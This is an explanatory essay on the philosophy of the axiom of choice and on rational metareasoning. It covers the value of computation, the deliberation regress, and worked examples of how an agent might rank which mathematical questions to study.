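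The axiom of choice implies that any two sets have the same size or one is larger, which seems right. It also implies Banach and Tarski's division of one ball into two, which seems wrong. Ash and Clarke-Doane argue that the analogy with physics fails here, because physicists with rival theories usually agree on the measurements, while mathematicians disagree about the intuitions that the axioms are supposed to fit. In 1973 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf also objected that Gödel never explained how anyone could know even the clearest mathematical facts. A realist can accept both points and conclude that we may never know whether the axiom is true. The effect criterion would then be false, because the question would be meaningful even though its answer could not affect any agent.

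The set theorist Joel David Hamkins holds that there are many universes of sets, all of which exist. The axiom of choice can be true in one and false in another, so an agent that asks whether the axiom is true has to say which universe it means. Saharon Shelah, another set theorist, has a related view. He compares a universe of ZFC to a human being, who is one of many, rather than to the sun.

Ash and Clarke-Doane defend a similar pluralism, modeled on the parallel postulate of geometry. The postulate is true of lines in Euclidean space and false of lines in hyperbolic space, and nobody thinks either is the wrong subject. Similarly, every set in the sense of ZFC has a choice function, while some sets in the sense of ZF with the axiom of determinacy do not. Both statements are true independently of what anyone thinks, so this pluralism is a form of realism. But two people who seem to disagree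 about choice can both be right, because they are talking about different kinds of sets.

Pluralism about sets needs a limit if an agent is going to rely on it. A pluralist might say that some universe satisfies even ZF plus the claim that a search for contradictions in ZF will halt, but an agent would still lose money by betting that the search will halt. Ash and Clarke-Doane raise the related question of whether consistency is a strict enough standard, since a consistent theory can imply false claims about consistency.

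They also suggest that pluralism about sets affects physics. They say that Banach and Tarski's division of a ball is physically possible relative to ZFC but not relative to ZF with determinacy. However, the two theories disagree only about collections of points in space, so an agent cutting a real ball would get the same results under either. If the results differed, the axiom of choice would matter to the agent.

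According to Ash and Clarke-Doane, the remaining question is the practical one of which concept of set to use for a given purpose. They argue that no further facts could settle it, not even facts about what one ought to do. If utilitarians and followers of Kant use "ought" in different senses, it may be true in each sense that one ought to use that sense, and someone who knows everything about both still has to decide which to follow.

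Yudkowsky also ends with a practical question, but he reaches it by denying that the axiom has any meaning for the agent. On the pluralist view, the axiom has several meanings, and the agent can understand all of them before choosing one or ignoring the matter. If the agent's purpose is to predict programs, a concept of set that satisfies the axiom of choice will work exactly as well as one that satisfies only ZF.

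## Choosing which mathematical questions to work on

An agent can choose to work only on mathematical questions that could affect its actions, whether or not the effect criterion is true. But almost any question about a program could affect an action in some circumstances, and no agent has time to work on them all. It would be more useful for the agent to rank the questions and start with those that will probably make the most difference to what it does.

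### The value of a computation

The value of information measures how much an answer would be worth to an agent, not counting the computing time needed to find it. An agent that works on a mathematical question uses computing time and may not find the answer. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, credits I. J. Good with the insight that thinking can be treated like an experiment, which uses resources and has several possible results. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, trace this idea to 1952, when Good distinguished "Type I" rationality, which ignores the resources that reasoning uses, from "Type II", which takes them into account.

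In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory of how an AI should choose its computations. If the agent acts as soon as a computation *c* is finished, the value of *c* is

VOC(*c*) = Σ P(*r*) × max EU(*a* | *r*) − max EU(*a*) − cost(*c*)

This is the formula for the value of information with two changes. The sum covers every possible result *r* of the computation, including "no answer found", and the last term subtracts the utility lost by computing. The full definition, in *Learning to select computations* (2017), also allows for later computations and subtracts the utility lost by performing them. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises the ideal procedure as repeatedly performing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then acting.

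Delay is often the biggest drawback of further calculation. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman describe a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. An automated assistant has to decide whether to recommend a ventilator. More calculation would improve its estimate of the probability of respiratory failure, but if her lungs are failing, treatment helps less the later it starts. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same trade-off to AI agents that operate software through its on-screen interface, where reasoning, using tools and checking results all take time.

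The most uncertain question is not always the most valuable to answer. In an example from Pérez Carballo, someone predicts how two coins will land. The first is fair, and the second has a 70% chance of heads. A correct prediction pays $0 for heads-heads, $5 for heads-tails, $10 for tails-heads and $15 for tails-tails, with the first coin named first. The best prediction is tails-heads, which is worth $3.50 on average. Learning how the first coin lands would raise that average by $0.75, while learning how the second lands would raise it by $2.25, even though the first coin is harder to predict.

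### Three questions with numbers

Suppose a delivery company's AI values everything in dollars and is considering three mathematical questions.

An AI must decide tomorrow whether to switch to a new routing program. Switching gains 1,000 if the program always finishes in time and loses 2,000 if it doesn't. The AI thinks there is a 60% chance that it does, so switching has an expected value of 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 2,000 = −200, and the AI would keep the old program. If it knew the answer before deciding, it would switch only if the program always finishes in time, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 1,000 = 600. A search for a proof costs 50 and has a 90% chance of settling the question. The AI would learn nothing from a failed search.

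**Is a certain encryption method secure?** There is a 1% chance that the company will have to choose an encryption method for a huge payment network in ten years. If it does, knowing the answer would be worth a million. Research would cost 1,500 and has a 20% chance of finding the answer.

**Is the axiom of choice true?** Studying this costs 100. Nothing the company cares about depends on the answer, and no proof from ZF could settle it. But the study has a 5% chance of producing a new proof method that saves the company 4,000.

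| Question | Expected gain | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 0.9 × 600 = 540 | 50 | 490 |
| Encryption | 0.01 × 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Axiom of choice, answer only | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Axiom of choice, including the possible method | 0.05 × 4,000 = 200 | 100 | 100 |

The routing search has a 54% chance of changing what the AI does and the encryption research has at most a 0.2% chance, yet they have nearly the same value. A sensible ranking therefore has to consider how much an effect matters as well as how probable it is. The ranking also depends on the budget. Each dollar spent on routing returns $10.80, compared with $1.33 for encryption, so an AI short of computing power should start with routing.

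The encryption research might also be able to wait. If the AI did it only when the company turned out to need it, the expected value would be 0.01 × (0.2 × 1,000,000 − 1,500) = 1,985, almost four times the value of starting now. Starting early makes sense only if the research would take longer than the notice the company would get. Mathematical research often takes decades, so there is good practical reason to begin some of it before anyone needs the result.

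Working on whether the axiom of choice is true has positive value for the AI only because it could lead to a new proof method, which the AI could discover whether the axiom was true or false. Set theorists, for example, have used Cohen's method of forcing on many other problems without learning whether the axiom is true. An AI should therefore replace "Is the axiom of choice true?" on its list with questions such as "What can one prove with it?" Whether a proof exists is an arithmetical question, and the answer can save the AI work.

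### Calculating the value also has a cost

The AI had to do some work to fill in the table. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, wrote that it would be realistic to treat calculation as an act that one decides on, but he suspected that any formal attempt to do so would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, sets out the regress with someone who is deciding how much to save for retirement:

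1. The person can simply pick an amount.
2. They can first think about the amount, so they also have to choose a way of thinking about it.
3. They can first compare ways of thinking, so they have to choose a way of comparing them.
4. They can think about how to make that comparison, and so on without end.

Hacking replied to Savage that we can include as many of these levels as we like and ignore the time and effort the last one takes. His example was a scientist who spends ten minutes deciding whether to run a simulation that will take a computer hours. Icard agrees about this example but points out that Hacking doesn't explain how we know that the ignored time and effort will always be small.

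Icard models the example numerically. A scientist has to report whether roads will be icy, and both outcomes are equally likely. Reporting ice is worth 15 if correct and −20 if not. Reporting no ice is worth 10 if correct and −25 if not. An exact calculation reduces the payoff by 2.5 and has a 60% chance of producing nothing, but any answer it produces is 90% reliable. A simulation also reduces the payoff by 2.5 and always gives an answer, which is 75% reliable. The scientist can find out beforehand whether the exact calculation will work, which reduces the payoff by 1.

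| Strategy | Expected utility after costs |
|---|---|
| Report immediately | −2.5 |
| Attempt the exact calculation | −0.4 |
| Run the simulation | 1.25 |
| Check whether the exact calculation will work, then choose | 2.35 |

(Icard's figures for the last two strategies are lower because of arithmetic errors, but the last strategy is best either way.) Thinking about how to think is worthwhile here. But the model leaves out the time needed to build it, which is the next level of the regress.

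Some theorists have tried to analyse all the levels at once by taking the limit of the hierarchy, which typically has uncountably many levels. Thorstad doubts that this problem has much to do with those that people with limited minds face. Icard argues that we should stop expecting decision theory to guide every choice. Consulting the theory is a form of deliberation, and in some situations the best choice by the theory's standards is to act without deliberating. An agent that consulted it every time would therefore sometimes violate it.

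Russell and Subramanian give a more practical response in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. They note that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. They propose evaluating whole programs instead, and choosing the one that performs best on a given machine in a given environment. The designer's time is also limited, so this doesn't end the regress, but the designer does the analysis once and the agent uses the resulting program for many decisions.

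Simple rules for deciding how much to compute can work well. Icard simulated 100,000 random decision problems in which an agent could draw samples from a model of the world before acting, with a penalty for each sample. The best agents that always took a fixed number of samples scored 67.4 on average. An agent that used a five-step rule to take more samples when the penalty was low scored 68.5, even though each use of the rule counted as an extra sample. Trying to choose perfectly can be worse than not trying. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that a good reasoner will often reach the same solution with less effort if it doesn't analyze which computations to do.

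The usual shortcut is to value each computation by how much it would improve the agent's decision if the agent acted immediately afterwards. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) discusses methods of this general kind for programs that plan by simulating sequences of actions, including programs that play Go. The shortcut is poorly suited to mathematics. Suppose the proof about the routing program needs two lemmas that cost 25 each, and neither would change the AI's decision without the other. The immediate value of working on either lemma is −25, so the AI would never start, although the whole project is worth 490. An agent that ranks mathematical questions has to evaluate whole projects, which makes the estimates harder.

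### Unforeseen uses of number theory

The main objection to the ranking is that nobody can tell in advance which mathematics will be useful. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the number theorist G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that it seemed very unlikely anyone would for many years. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used number theory to design the RSA encryption system, which businesses and governments around the world adopted. Clifford Cocks had found essentially the same system in 1973 while working for British intelligence, which kept it secret.

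A toy version uses 33, which is 3 × 11. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original number. Anyone may know the 33 and the instruction to cube, but the recipient keeps the 7 secret. Someone who could factor 33 could work out the 7, so real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, which are far harder to factor. A theorem Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century guarantees that decryption recovers the message.

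A defender of the ranking can reply that "probable effect" includes unlikely uses. If someone in 1940 had given number theory a 1% chance of becoming important for secret communication, that chance would have counted in the ranking in proportion to its size, as it did for the encryption question above. Hardy's example therefore shows that people can underestimate probabilities, which is no reason to stop using them.

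This reply is correct, but it helps only if someone can estimate the probability. Reducing the 1% chance in the encryption example to 0.1% changes the value of the research from 500 to −1,300, and it is hard to see what evidence would favor one probability over the other. In 1940 nobody had described a system like RSA. An agent can set aside some probability for uses it hasn't imagined, but it has little to base the number on.

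Past research provides some evidence about which questions will prove useful. One could count how many of a field's theorems from a century ago have since had a practical use. Famous successes such as RSA are a biased sample, because people seldom mention the theorems that nobody has used. A count would give only an average for a field, so it could help divide effort between number theory and geometry but would be little help in judging a particular conjecture. It seems reasonable to rank individual questions when a decision is near, and otherwise to spread a modest amount of effort over many fields.

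Hardy's example gives much less support for studying whether the axiom of choice is true. Euler's theorem is about finite calculations, so someone could always have built a machine whose behaviour depended on it. The conservativity theorem rules this out for the axiom of choice. Studying the axiom could still produce methods with surprising uses, and the objection does apply to those methods.

### Accuracy and explanation

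One can also assign a value to a question without considering any practical decision. Pérez Carballo does this by measuring value in epistemic utility instead of money. Epistemic utility is how good it is to have certain degrees of belief, given what is true. The value of a question is then the expected improvement in one's beliefs from learning the answer.

The Brier score, a common measure of this kind, penalises a degree of belief by its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. In a simple version of the score, someone who believes a statement to degree *c* has an expected penalty of *c*(1 − *c*), and learning the answer removes that penalty. Learning about the fair coin removes a penalty of 0.25, and learning about the biased one removes 0.21. Asking about the fair coin is therefore better for accuracy, although asking about the biased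 one was better for winning the prize money.

By the same measure, an agent that gives the axiom of choice a probability of 0.5 would gain as much accuracy from learning whether it is true as it could from the answer to any yes-or-no question. For an agent with ordinary goals, the answer has no practical value. By either standard, though, trying to prove or refute the axiom from ZF would be a waste of time.

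If only accuracy mattered, learning whether the number of grains of sand on a beach is odd could be worth as much as learning a law of physics. Pérez Carballo therefore adds a preference for answers that explain. Suppose a coin lands tails at least nine times in ten tosses. One explanation is that the coin is heavily biased. Another gives the exact position of the hand, the force and the wind for every toss. Pérez Carballo considers the bias a better explanation because the result would have been much the same if someone had sneezed or held the coin differently.

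He measures this by how far the probability of the result *e* changes under a fixed list of *n* suppositions *s*:

Resilience = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ (P(*e*) − P(*e* if *s* had been the case))²

All the probabilities assume that the explanation is true. If the coin has a 95% chance of tails on each toss, *e* has a probability of about 0.91, and small changes to the tosses don't alter that probability, so the resilience is 1. The detailed explanation makes *e* certain. But if the coin is fair and any of the listed changes would make all ten tosses unpredictable again, the probability falls to about 0.01 after such a change, and the resilience is only about 0.02.

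The measure depends on which suppositions are on the list, and Pérez Carballo leaves open how to weigh resilience against accuracy. He uses the measure to decide between questions that are otherwise equal. This improves on using accuracy alone but does not give a complete ranking of mathematical questions.

The answer to a mathematical question can explain a lot but have little practical value, or the reverse. Goodstein's theorem explains why a Goodstein sequence stops whatever its starting number, whereas calculating every term explains only one case. Yet the theorem would save very little effort for an agent that uses Peano arithmetic. The answer to the routing question is worth hundreds of dollars but may explain only the behaviour of one program. Some answers have both kinds of value. For example, a theorem about why programs of a certain type run slowly could help an agent choose between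 hundreds of them.

### Curiosity as a goal

An agent might want to know the answers to mathematical questions for their own sake. If it values knowing whether a conjecture is true at 200, and searching for a proof would take effort it values at 50 and has a 60% chance of success, the search is worth 0.6 × 200 − 50 = 70. The practical ranking can include this desire like any other goal, so the two do not conflict.

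However, including curiosity makes the ranking less selective, because any question that interests the agent affects how it spends its time. Someone who wanted to use the ranking to criticise set theory would have to exclude this effect and justify discounting mathematicians' curiosity. People accept curiosity as a reason to study distant galaxies, and it is hard to see why infinite sets should be different.

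A designer might also make an agent curious for practical reasons. Russell and Subramanian propose judging a program by its overall performance instead of requiring a justification for every computation. An agent that spent 5% of its time on whatever mathematics it found interesting would waste much of that time, but it might still do better than one that worked only on questions whose usefulness it could estimate. The curious agent could have started on number theory in 1940 without predicting RSA. It might also become curious about the axiom of choice and study the models in which it holds and those in which it fails.
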